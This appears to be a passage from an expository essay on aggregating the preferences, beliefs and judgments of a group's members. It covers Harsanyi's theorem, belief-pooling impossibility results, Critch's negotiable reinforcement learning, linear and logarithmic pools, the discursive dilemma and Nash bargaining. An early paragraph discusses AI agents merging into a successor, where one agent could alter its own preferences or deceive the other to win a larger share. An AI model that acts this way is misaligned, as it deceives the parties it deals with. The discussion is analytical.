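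Adding up utilities also requires knowing them, and often the only way to learn them is to ask. Under relative utilitarianism, Sam could falsely claim that Bangkok is as bad for him as Cardiff. Bangkok's sum would then fall to 0.75, leaving Amsterdam and Cardiff tied at 1. If the couple tossed a coin to choose between those two, Sam's expected utility would be 0.5, compared with the 0.4 he would get from Bangkok.

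A third commenter suggested that two artificial agents could prevent broken promises by jointly building a successor, checking that it runs the code they agreed on, and handing over their resources to it. Ngo points out that the agents can merge their utility functions only if these are written explicitly in their code, which is not the case for neural networks. An agent could also change its real preferences before the merger, for example by making itself furious at the thought of getting no cake, so that it could honestly demand a larger share. The commenter proposed using each agent's history to work out what it originally wanted. Ngo doubts that this would be reliable, because agents that are better at detecting deception will face others that are better at deceiving.

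Members who could trust each other would still do better with a weighted sum, so these objections do not refute the frontier argument. But they mean that a group may have good reason to stay divided even when all its members can see a merger that would benefit everyone.

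## Members who hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the members agree about probabilities. Ruth and Sam want different cities, but if they toss a coin to choose between two, both know the chances are even. Many disagreements also involve beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people disagree widely about how to get them.

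Theorists usually study such disagreements in Savage's framework, where members choose among acts. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. A bet on the weather, for example, pays one amount if it rains and another if it doesn't. Each member ranks acts by expected utility, using her own probabilities. If the group has one utility function and one probability function, each a compromise between the members' own, it will sometimes refuse an act that every member wants.

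### A bet that both members want

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks the chance is 30%. For simplicity, let each person's utility equal the dollars they gain or lose. A bookmaker offers them a bet in which Bob pays Alice $10 if it rains and Alice pays Bob $10 if it doesn't. The bookmaker charges each of them $1 either way.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected value |
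|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | +9 | −11 | +7, by her beliefs |
| Bob | −11 | +9 | +3, by his beliefs |
| Sum | −2 | −2 | −2, whatever the chance of rain |

Both want the bet. But a household that adds up their utilities loses 2 whether or not it rains, so it refuses, whatever probability it gives to rain.

Changing the weights doesn't help. Harsanyi's theorem still applies to gambles whose odds Alice and Bob agree on, such as coin tosses, so the household's utility must be some weighted sum of theirs. If Alice's dollars count double, the bookmaker can halve her stake to $5 and cover the difference. Alice and Bob then each expect to gain $3, but the household's weighted sum falls by 3 whichever way the bet turns out.

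The household could avoid the problem by giving Bob no weight, but then it would also have to adopt Alice's beliefs. Suppose it counts only her utility but puts the chance of rain at 60%. Consider an offer that gives Alice $1 if it rains, costs her $4 if it doesn't, and gives Bob $1 either way. Alice expects to gain 50 cents, so both want to accept. The household expects her to lose $1, so it refuses. Only a household that copies both Alice's values and her beliefs can accept every offer that both of them want.

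### The impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that its choices are always Pareto optimal. Under these conditions, the group's beliefs must be those of one member, called a dictator.

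*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) gives little reason to think that a group would do better by settling its beliefs and values together. It shows that a group that satisfies Savage's axioms and respects unanimous preferences must copy one member, a dictator, provided, roughly, that no member's utilities or probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. Without that condition, there can be other solutions. The theorem applies to a group with one given set of members, so it does not require a procedure that would work for every possible group.

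Even dictatorship violates the strong Pareto condition. If Alice is the dictator and is indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent too. But if Bob prefers one of them, strong Pareto requires the group to prefer it as well.

Replacing expected utility with one of its common rivals does not help either. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, extends the impossibility to a wide class of preferences under uncertainty. The only exception is when the members and the group all maximize expected utility and share the same beliefs.

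These theorems weaken the case for turning a composite agent into a single maximizer. Respecting what all the members want leads to a weighted sum of their utilities when they agree about probabilities. But if they disagree, a group with one set of beliefs and one set of values has to reject some bets that every member would accept.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Perhaps the group should overrule its members when they agree on a choice only because their beliefs differ. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either could back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to dying. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so he values the duel at 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and prefers it to not fighting. But one of them will die, so their utilities will sum to −4.

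The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The gentlemen disagree about which outcome is best and which is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not count the gentlemen's agreement as a reason in favor of the duel. They do not claim that the duel should be stopped.

Groups can also adopt rules through spurious unanimity. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Everyone therefore favors deciding by a two-thirds rule, though at least one side must be wrong.

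Gilboa and colleagues propose that unanimity should bind the group only when it does not rest on conflicting beliefs. Under their restricted Pareto condition, if the members agree on the probability of every outcome of two acts, and all are indifferent between the acts, then the group must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds if and only if the group's probabilities and utilities are both weighted sums of the members':

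P(E) = v₁P₁(E) + … + vₙPₙ(E)

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here E is any event and x any outcome, and the belief weights v₁, …, vₙ add up to 1. The theorem allows negative weights, and even a dictator, but stronger conditions can make all the weights positive. The two sets of weights can differ, so a household could trust Alice's forecasts more than Bob's and still count their interests equally.

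A condition about probabilities that members agree on also determines what the group believes when they disagree. The proof begins with an event to which every member gives a 50% chance. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, which means it also gives the event a 50% chance. The theorem assumes that members can divide events into ever less likely ones, as they could by adding more coin tosses. This lets the proof extend the result from 50% to all other probabilities.

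With equal weights, the household puts the chance of rain at 60% and refuses the bookmaker's bet. A society that averages the duelists' beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning and prefers no duel. As with Harsanyi's theorem, small violations of the conditions change the result only slightly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* shows that groups that nearly meet similar conditions have beliefs close to a weighted sum.

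### When members know different things

The restricted condition can still give a bad result if the members have different information. Suppose three horses are equally likely to win a race. Alice learns that horse 1 is lame, and Bob learns that horse 2 is. Alice now gives horses 2 and 3 a 50% chance each, and Bob does the same for horses 1 and 3. So both are indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet that pays if either of the others wins. The restricted condition then requires the group to be indifferent too. But if Alice and Bob told each other what they knew, they would be certain that horse 3 would win.

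*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a case like this, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato call complementary ignorance. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), a planner who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition already knows enough to avoid the mistake. The planner can see which outcomes each member has ruled out and rule out all of them.

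The geometric mean does this automatically, because it is zero whenever one member's probability is zero. Dietrich (2021) gives a more general argument for combining beliefs this way in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. He considers a group that maximizes expected utility and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs on evidence. Given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, such a group must add up its members' utilities but take a geometric mean of their probabilities. This result does not settle how every group should form its beliefs, since people can disagree without having different information. If Alice had ruled out horse 1 on a hunch, the group would have no good reason to rule it out too.

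### Other ways to weaken the conditions

The restricted condition also doesn't cover many joint ventures that seem worthwhile. Suppose a venture pays Alice $3 if it rains and costs her $1 if it doesn't, while Bob loses $1 if it rains and gains $3 if it doesn't. Both want to go ahead, but the condition does not apply because they disagree about the chance of rain.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that the venture passes. Everyone must favor the act, and some single set of beliefs must justify it for all of them. The venture passes because Alice and Bob would each expect to gain $1 if the chance of rain were 50%. The bookmaker's bet fails because it is good for Alice only if the chance of rain is above 55% and good for Bob only if it is below 45%. The rationale is that tastes cannot be mistaken, but when people trade because of incompatible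 beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* instead respects unanimity only under beliefs that society considers reasonable, which again leads to separate weighted sums for beliefs and utilities.

A group could also relax its own standards of rationality. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, trace the impossibility to a conflict between the Pareto condition and statewise dominance, the principle that an act is better if its outcome is better in every state. The bookmaker's bet shows the conflict, since both members want it but it lowers the household's total whatever the weather. Under their weaker condition, the group has to prefer an act if both principles favor it, but not if only one does. The resulting rule takes a weighted average of two scores. One is the sum of the members' expected utilities,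 each calculated with that member's own beliefs, and the other is an expected utility based on the group's beliefs. If both scores weight the members equally and count equally in the average, the bookmaker's bet scores (10 − 2)/2 = 4, so the household accepts it. The duel scores (0.2 − 4)/2 = −1.9, so society rejects it.

Peitler and Schlag describe another way around the problem, by Yves Sprumont, in which the group's preferences may depend on a reference set of relevant outcomes. Much then depends on who chooses that set, as with the set of possible options in Peitler and Schlag's own second rule.

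*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers members who are unsure of their own probabilities and so have a set of them. It shows that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone has the same set. Suppose both duelists think that the first man's chance of winning could be anything from 10% to 90%, and each ranks two options only if all these probabilities support the ranking. Neither man can then say that staying at home is at least as good as fighting, because he might have a 90% chance of winning. A principle that carries this shared reservation over to the group would stop the group from ranking staying at home above fighting, even though fighting brings the total down to −4 whoever wins. The paper therefore applies the principle only when members have the same tastes. The group then has its own set of probability functions. For each combination of one function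 from every member's set, the group's set must include a function built from that combination.

### Giving more weight to better predictors

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) keeps the full Pareto condition but drops the single set of beliefs and the fixed weights. Critch considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them, such as a couple buying a household robot or two nations sharing a powerful AI system. The parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Each party uses its own beliefs to compare plans for the machine, and these comparisons determine whether a plan is Pareto optimal.

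At the start, every Pareto optimal plan maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated with that party's own beliefs. Once the machine has observed something, its choices affect only the part of each expectation that concerns what it actually saw. For two members, A and B, it therefore has to maximize

w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[U_A | o] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[U_B | o]

where o is everything observed so far and P_A(o) is the probability that A's original beliefs gave to it, given the machine's own actions. E_A[U_A | o] is the utility that A would now expect. Each member's weight is in effect multiplied by how strongly that member predicted the evidence. We can rescale the new weights to add up to 1:

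new w_A = w_A · P_A(o) / (w_A · P_A(o) + w_B · P_B(o))

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, tomorrow's weather changes them as follows.

| Weather | Alice's weight × prediction | Bob's weight × prediction | Alice's new weight | Bob's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No rain | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

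This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, but it changes both what the machine predicts and whose interests it serves. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

Suppose a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob tomorrow, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. The robot gives the whole cake to anyone whose weight is above two-thirds, because 30 times that weight is more than 20, the weighted total from an equal split. Alice therefore gets the cake if it rains, and Bob gets it if it doesn't. Today she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and he expects 0.7 × 30 = 21, so both prefer this plan to an equal split. In Critch's version, they disagree about whether the cake will look red or green, and each is 90% sure, so both expect 27.

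No fixed weights can do as well for both. Bob gets no cake if Alice's weight is above two-thirds, Alice gets none if it is below one-third, and the robot splits the cake if it is in between. At exactly two-thirds or one-third there are ties, but the member with less weight still can't expect more than 20.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tried the method on a simulated agent crossing a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five would slip. When no moves slipped, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves. By then the second party's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its original value. On a slippery lake, the agent's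 first move slipped. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later evidence could restore it.

### Whether the loser would keep the deal

Once it has rained, Bob gets no cake and has good reason to want a new agreement. Desai and colleagues used simulations to estimate the losing party's expected reward at each step. On the lake without slips, the second party's expected reward dropped sharply when the agent turned toward goal 1. On the slippery lake, the first party no longer expected to do well after one move. The researchers acknowledge that a party in this position might be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, likewise say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties still honor them after the bets are settled.

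The deal is safer if the parties have given control to a machine and cannot take it back, but Critch and Russell note that in practice the parties usually remain part of the machine's environment. A divided person has no outside party to enforce such a deal between her subagents.

Critch lists further difficulties. Serving Alice alone is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem does not ensure that each party does better than it would without a deal. Parties may lie about their beliefs, their wishes or their alternatives. If Alice knows that Bob has seen a forecast she hasn't, she should want to see it too before betting against him, perhaps in exchange for some of her weight.

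Even if both keep the deal, it might be a bad one. The robot's plan produces a total utility of 30 whatever the weather, while an equal split would produce 40. If the chance of rain is really 60%, Alice gets 18 on average and Bob gets 12, both less than the 20 each would get from an equal split. By Gilboa and colleagues' standard, their agreement is as spurious as the duelists'. This is a good reason for a planner responsible for their welfare to refuse the plan, but it is less relevant to predicting what Alice and Bob would sign, because each expects to win.

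### Why the agent has no ordinary utility function

When it rains, the robot would rather give Alice the whole cake than split it, but when it doesn't rain, its preference reverses. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the weather for its own sake, so no fixed utility function over divisions of the cake can explain both choices. The robot violates Savage's requirement that an agent rank outcomes the same way in every state.

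When the composite agent chooses a plan at the start, it ranks plans and lotteries over them by a weighted sum of two expected utilities. This ranking satisfies all the VNM axioms, including independence. We could also give the agent a utility function over combinations of cake and weather.

Critch also describes the robot as a single expected-utility maximizer that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in. In one world, Alice's beliefs are correct and her utility function is the right one to maximize. In the other, the same is true of Bob's. The initial weights are the robot's probabilities for the two worlds. It therefore initially gives rain a 60% chance, and if it rains, it becomes 75% confident that it is in Alice's world.

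Critch calls this hidden fact about the world a fiction, because the weather is not evidence about whose wishes matter. But he suggests it might explain why many people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world. If a person has several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, and gives more influence to those that predict well, the resulting shift in her values could feel like discovering a moral truth.

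## Combining probabilities and judgments into a group view

Members who want to act together often need a joint opinion as well as a joint plan. Suppose Alice still gives rain a 90% chance, Bob has moved up to 50%, and their household wants one forecast. Both only want the forecast to be good, so we can set aside the conflict between pooling beliefs and pooling values. But they must choose how to average their probabilities, and the two standard methods give different answers.

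### Two averages

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities. For each possible state x,

L(x) = w₁P₁(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x)

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

G(x) = P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ / Z

Here Z is the sum of the geometric means over all the states. With equal weights, the linear pool gives a 0.70 chance of rain. For the logarithmic pool, the geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.671 for rain and √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.224 for no rain, and dividing by Z gives a 0.75 chance of rain. The calculation is easier with odds. Alice's odds on rain are 9 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 1. The geometric mean of 9 and 1 is 3, so the pooled odds are 3 to 1. Equivalently, the logarithmic pool averages the members' log odds.

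We can derive each pool as the distribution that is closest, on average, to the members' own. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who believes Q then expects to score D(Q‖P) less by announcing P instead of Q. This divergence is zero if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. D(Q‖P) and D(P‖Q) usually differ, so the answer depends on whether the group's distribution comes first or second.

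If the group's distribution Q comes first, the weighted average is

Σ wᵢD(Q‖Pᵢ) = D(Q‖G) − log Z

because the weighted sum of the members' log probabilities is the logarithm of their geometric mean, Z·G(x). Since Z does not depend on Q, the average is smallest when Q = G, the logarithmic pool. If Q comes second, the average is

Σ wᵢD(Pᵢ‖Q) = D(L‖Q) + a term that does not contain Q

and it is smallest when Q = L, the linear pool. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) gives both identities, and Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the logarithmic pool to subagents inside neural networks.

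The linear pool thus minimizes the average loss that members expect, each by her own beliefs, from announcing the group's forecast. The logarithmic pool minimizes the average loss that the group would expect, by its own beliefs, from announcing a member's forecast. The first quantity seems more relevant to members deciding whether to accept a joint forecast, but other measures of distance are possible. For example, *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) pairs linear pooling with squared distance. The derivations therefore help us choose a pool only if we already have a reason to prefer one measure.

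### Pooling before or after the evidence

Suppose Alice and Bob see a barometer reading that is four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. By Bayes' rule, each of them multiplies the odds on rain by 4. They could pool their opinions before or after this update.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | odds 3 × 4 = 12, or 0.923 | odds √(36 × 4) = 12, or 0.923 |
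| Linear | 0.70 becomes 0.903 | (0.973 + 0.8)/2 ≈ 0.886 |

The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether people update on the evidence before or after pooling, because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by 4 and so multiplies their geometric mean by 4. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that without it, someone who controls when a piece of information comes out can influence the group's opinion.

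Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, doubt that a group should always want this property. In their example, two people who are equally expert about horses disagree about whether Sugar won yesterday's race. When a newspaper reports that she did, the one who expected it has the better record, so it seems natural to give him more weight from then on. A theorem Howard Raiffa published in 1968 shows that if the group multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had given to the evidence, the linear pool gives the same answer whether the group pools or updates first.

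Suppose the barometer gives this reading before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Alice therefore expected the reading with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and Bob with probability 0.5. Dividing each by their sum, 1.24, gives new weights of about 0.597 and 0.403. The weighted mean of their updated probabilities of a wet day, 0.973 and 0.8, is 0.903, the same as if they had pooled first. When updated this way, the weights behave like probabilities that each member is right, as they do in Critch's machine for two owners.

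### What else distinguishes the two pools

With the linear pool, the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List report a theorem by János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and by Kevin McConway, that when there are at least three possible states, the linear pool is the only rule that has this property and also adopts the members' probabilities whenever they agree on everything. Pooling event by event lets a committee deal with one question at a time, and adding hail to the agenda can't change its forecast of snow. But it also forces the group to keep each member's weight the same across all questions. If the household trusted Alice more about the weather and Bob more about train strikes, its probabilities for all the possible outcomes might not sum to one.

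The logarithmic pool can depend on how finely the group divides the possibilities. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 1/2 chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses those numbers. If they pool only "rain" and "no rain", the chance of no rain stays at 1/2. If they pool all three possibilities, it rises to about 0.515, even though both forecasters put it at 1/2, because their disagreement about heavy and light rain lowers the geometric means for those two outcomes.

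The pools also differ in whether they preserve independence. Suppose Alice gives both rain and a strike a 90% chance, Bob gives both 50%, and each thinks the two events are independent. Alice's probability for rain and a strike together is 0.81 and Bob's is 0.25, so the linear pool gives 0.53. But it gives each event 0.70, so independence would require a joint probability of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The household would therefore treat rain as a sign of a strike, although neither Alice nor Bob does. The logarithmic pool gives 0.75 for each event and 0.75² for both, so they stay independent.

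This works because each member's probabilities are a product of one factor for the weather and one for the strike. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) calls preserving such products "factorization preservation" and distinguishes it from preserving the independence of every pair of events. Dietrich and List point out that neither pool preserves independence for every pair unless one member has all the weight. They also question whether a group should want to, since some independence is accidental and reflects no insight into causes.

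Under the logarithmic pool, if one member assigns a state zero probability, the group does too, as in the case of the lame horses. If the members between them rule out every state, the pool is undefined, so theorists usually assume that nobody assigns a zero. Very small probabilities still have a large effect. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), reports of 0.001 and 0.5 pool to about 0.03, whereas the linear pool would give 0.25.

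### When members have private information

Both pools put the household's forecast between Alice's 90% and Bob's 50%, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose that both began at 50% and then each looked at a different, independent piece of evidence. Bob is still at 50%, so his evidence favored neither side. Someone who had seen all the evidence would agree with Alice that the chance is 90%. If Bob's evidence had also brought him to 90%, the combined odds would be 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or almost 99%.

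In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each rule is correct. Multiplying the odds, as in this example, is right if all members started from even odds and their evidence is independent both when it rains and when it doesn't. (If they started from other odds, the group must divide out the extra copy of the starting odds.) Averaging is right if the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. In their simulations, each rule recovered the true probability when its assumptions held.

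A more ambitious approach treats the members' opinions as evidence and applies Bayes' rule. This requires a view about how each member's opinion depends on the truth and on the others' opinions. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for geometric pooling*, find conditions under which this approach gives the same result as the logarithmic pool, but describe them as restrictive.

### How accurate pooled forecasts are

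Forecasting studies often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The linear pool never scores worse than the average of its members' scores. If it rains, Alice scores 0.01 and Bob 0.25, an average of 0.13, while their linear pool scores 0.09. If it stays dry, they score 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53, and the pool scores 0.49. The logarithmic pool can score worse than the average, as it does here if it stays dry, when its forecast of 0.75 scores about 0.56.

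The guarantee is modest, because the pool can still do worse than its best member. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines repeated forecasts by an AI system, notes that averaging log odds keeps the result further from 50% when the forecasts agree and reduces the damage from a failed run. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails and counts as 50%, the linear pool falls by about nine percentage points and the logarithmic pool by about four.

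Pooling forecasts seems to matter more than small changes to the formula. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the mean, trimmed mean and median of ten AI forecasts all did much better than a single forecast chosen at random, and that minor variations on averaging added little. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which twelve language models together were statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people. Discounting old forecasts also helps when forecasts arrive over a long period. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) reports that a weighted median favoring forecasts made since the latest apparent shift in opinion outperformed standard methods.

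Another correction, called extremizing, pushes the pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying the pooled log odds by a number greater than 1. Multiplying by √3, for example, would move the household's logarithmic pool from 75% to about 87%. The rationale is that members who each have private evidence are more cautious than someone with all of it would be. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* reports that a similar correction raised its system's performance to that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

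But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log odds of its averaged AI forecasts by √3, the Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Extremizing can help only if the pooled forecasts are too cautious. A group should therefore estimate the factor from its own track record instead of borrowing one that worked elsewhere.

### The discursive dilemma

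Courts and committees often have to answer yes or no rather than state a probability. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
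|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises while a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

The court would have avoided this contradiction by pooling probabilities. If we count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the linear pool gives 2/3 for a valid contract, 2/3 for a breach and 1/3 for both, which is consistent. The contradiction appears only when the court turns every probability above one half into a yes. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* makes the contrast general. The kinds of axioms that lead to linear pooling for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments.

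List and Pettit prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (for every proposition, she accepts it or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). No rule can guarantee that the group's judgments have these three properties too if it also meets three conditions:

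- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member's own set has the three properties.
- Anonymity: it does not matter which members hold which views.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The example of the judges shows why. By anonymity and systematicity, the court's view of a proposition depends only on how many judges support it. P (a valid contract), Q (a breach) and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the court accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", the negation of the third proposition, but this implies P, which the court has rejected. Similar arguments work for larger courts. With two judges,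 one can accept "P and Q" while the other accepts its negation, so the court must accept both or neither.

### Ways out of the dilemma

If the judges vote only on the verdict, the defendant is found not liable, but the court has no collective view about the contract or the breach and so cannot give reasons for its decision. If they vote only on the premises and derive the verdict, the defendant is found liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. Premise voting also gives judges a reason to lie. Judge 1 could get the verdict she believes in by voting against the contract's validity.

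Both procedures give up systematicity because they treat some propositions differently from others. More generally, a group can rank the questions by priority, vote on them in order, and skip any that earlier answers have settled.

| Order of questions | Result | Majority overruled on |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | Valid contract, breach, liable | Liability |
| Liability, contract, breach | Not liable, valid contract, no breach | Breach |
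| Liability, breach, contract | Not liable, breach, no valid contract | Contract |

Every order of deciding the propositions produces consistent judgments, but whoever chooses the order can choose the verdict. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which propositions are the premises, since one person may infer the verdict from the facts while another is surer of the verdict than of the facts. Many groups decide issues in the order they come up. A political party might announce tax cuts in January and more defense spending in June, each with majority support. When it considers other spending in September, its earlier promises limit the positions it can consistently take.

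Groups can also use premises when they pool probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, propose pooling opinions on basic events first, then on the events derived from them. The basic probabilities may not fully determine the derived ones. If the court assigns a probability of 2/3 to a valid contract and 2/3 to a breach, the probability of both could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

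Other ways to avoid the problem drop other requirements. A court that gives up anonymity can let its president decide, perhaps only when the majority contradicts itself. Discussion may also bring members' views into a pattern that prevents such contradictions. If an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no, the majority always agrees with the middle member, whose views are consistent.

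The group can instead give up completeness and accept only propositions with very large majorities. With k questions, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For the court's three questions, that means more than two-thirds, so all three judges would have to agree. They aren't unanimous on any question, so the court would accept nothing. This leaves gaps like those in a veto committee's preferences, but a court has to reach a verdict, whereas a couple who disagree can keep the tickets they have.

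### Whether a group has its own attitudes

List and Pettit describe a workplace case in which three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a raise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to give it up if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
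| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A majority accepts each premise, so if the company votes on premises, it buys the guard even though every employee opposes buying it. If all three employees had thought the guard wouldn't work, they would have voted the same way on the raise, but the company would have kept the raise. The employees' views on the raise therefore don't determine what the company decides about it.

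This is the core of the case for group agency. List and Pettit argue that a group can pursue its purposes rationally only if it forms consistent judgments and upholds them, because members and outsiders will expect it to answer for what it has said. But their theorem implies that a group cannot always be consistent if every judgment simply follows the members' views on the same question. A group that puts consistency first will sometimes hold and act on views that few or none of its members hold. To predict or argue with such a group, we have to consider what it has already accepted, much as we would with a person.

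A skeptic can reply that "the company's view" is only shorthand, because the employees' votes on the premises and the voting rule completely determine the decision. No one in the company believes the guard is worth the money, and the company has no separate mind that could believe it.

The theorem doesn't refute this reply. It shows that "the company believes the guard is worth it" cannot mean "most employees believe the guard is worth it", but the sentence could still be shorthand for a longer description of votes and rules. For a group with a history, that description would have to include old decisions, some made by people who have since left, so the shorthand may be indispensable in practice. Anyone content with decision theory's "as if" descriptions of people also has little reason to reject them for companies. Neither point will persuade someone who thinks a belief requires a conscious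 believer.

The question has practical consequences when a group causes harm. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a board that is liable if its corporate credence that a product would injure people was above some threshold. A court would need a rule for combining the directors' opinions into that credence, and with a linear pool the result could depend on whether the court pools before or after updating on the evidence. A skeptic would prefer to ask what each director believed and why the directors chose their procedure. But if every director had voted as the employees did, each could truthfully say that she had opposed the decision.

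Being consistent also does not make the company the kind of group Harsanyi described. If the employees' votes express their preferences, the company chooses something they all consider worse, which violates the Pareto condition. The company's defenders could reply that the employees, like the duelists, agree for conflicting reasons, since each rejects the guard because of a premise the other two accept.

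## The Nash bargaining solution, its rivals and the role of threats

Two members who merge their plans should end up on the Pareto frontier, but the arguments for weighted sums don't determine which point they will choose. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose any of three plans for a joint business, or a lottery over them. The first plan is worth 0 to Alice and 5 to Bob, the second 6 and 4, and the third 11 and 0. If they fail to agree, each gets 0.

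This is a bargaining problem. It consists of a set of possible agreements, written as pairs of utilities, and a disagreement point, the pair that results if the talks fail. Because of the lotteries, the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 5) to (6, 4) and from there to (11, 0). A bargaining solution is a rule that selects an agreement in every such problem.

### Nash's axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two bargainers who are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. He then proposed four conditions on the solution:

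- Efficiency: the bargainers never settle on an agreement if another would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the two members' utilities leaves the set of possible agreements unchanged, both gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero of a member's utility does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the bargainers would not have chosen does not change the one they choose.

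Only one rule satisfies all four. If d_A and d_B are the utilities at the disagreement point, it selects the agreement with the largest Nash product:

(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

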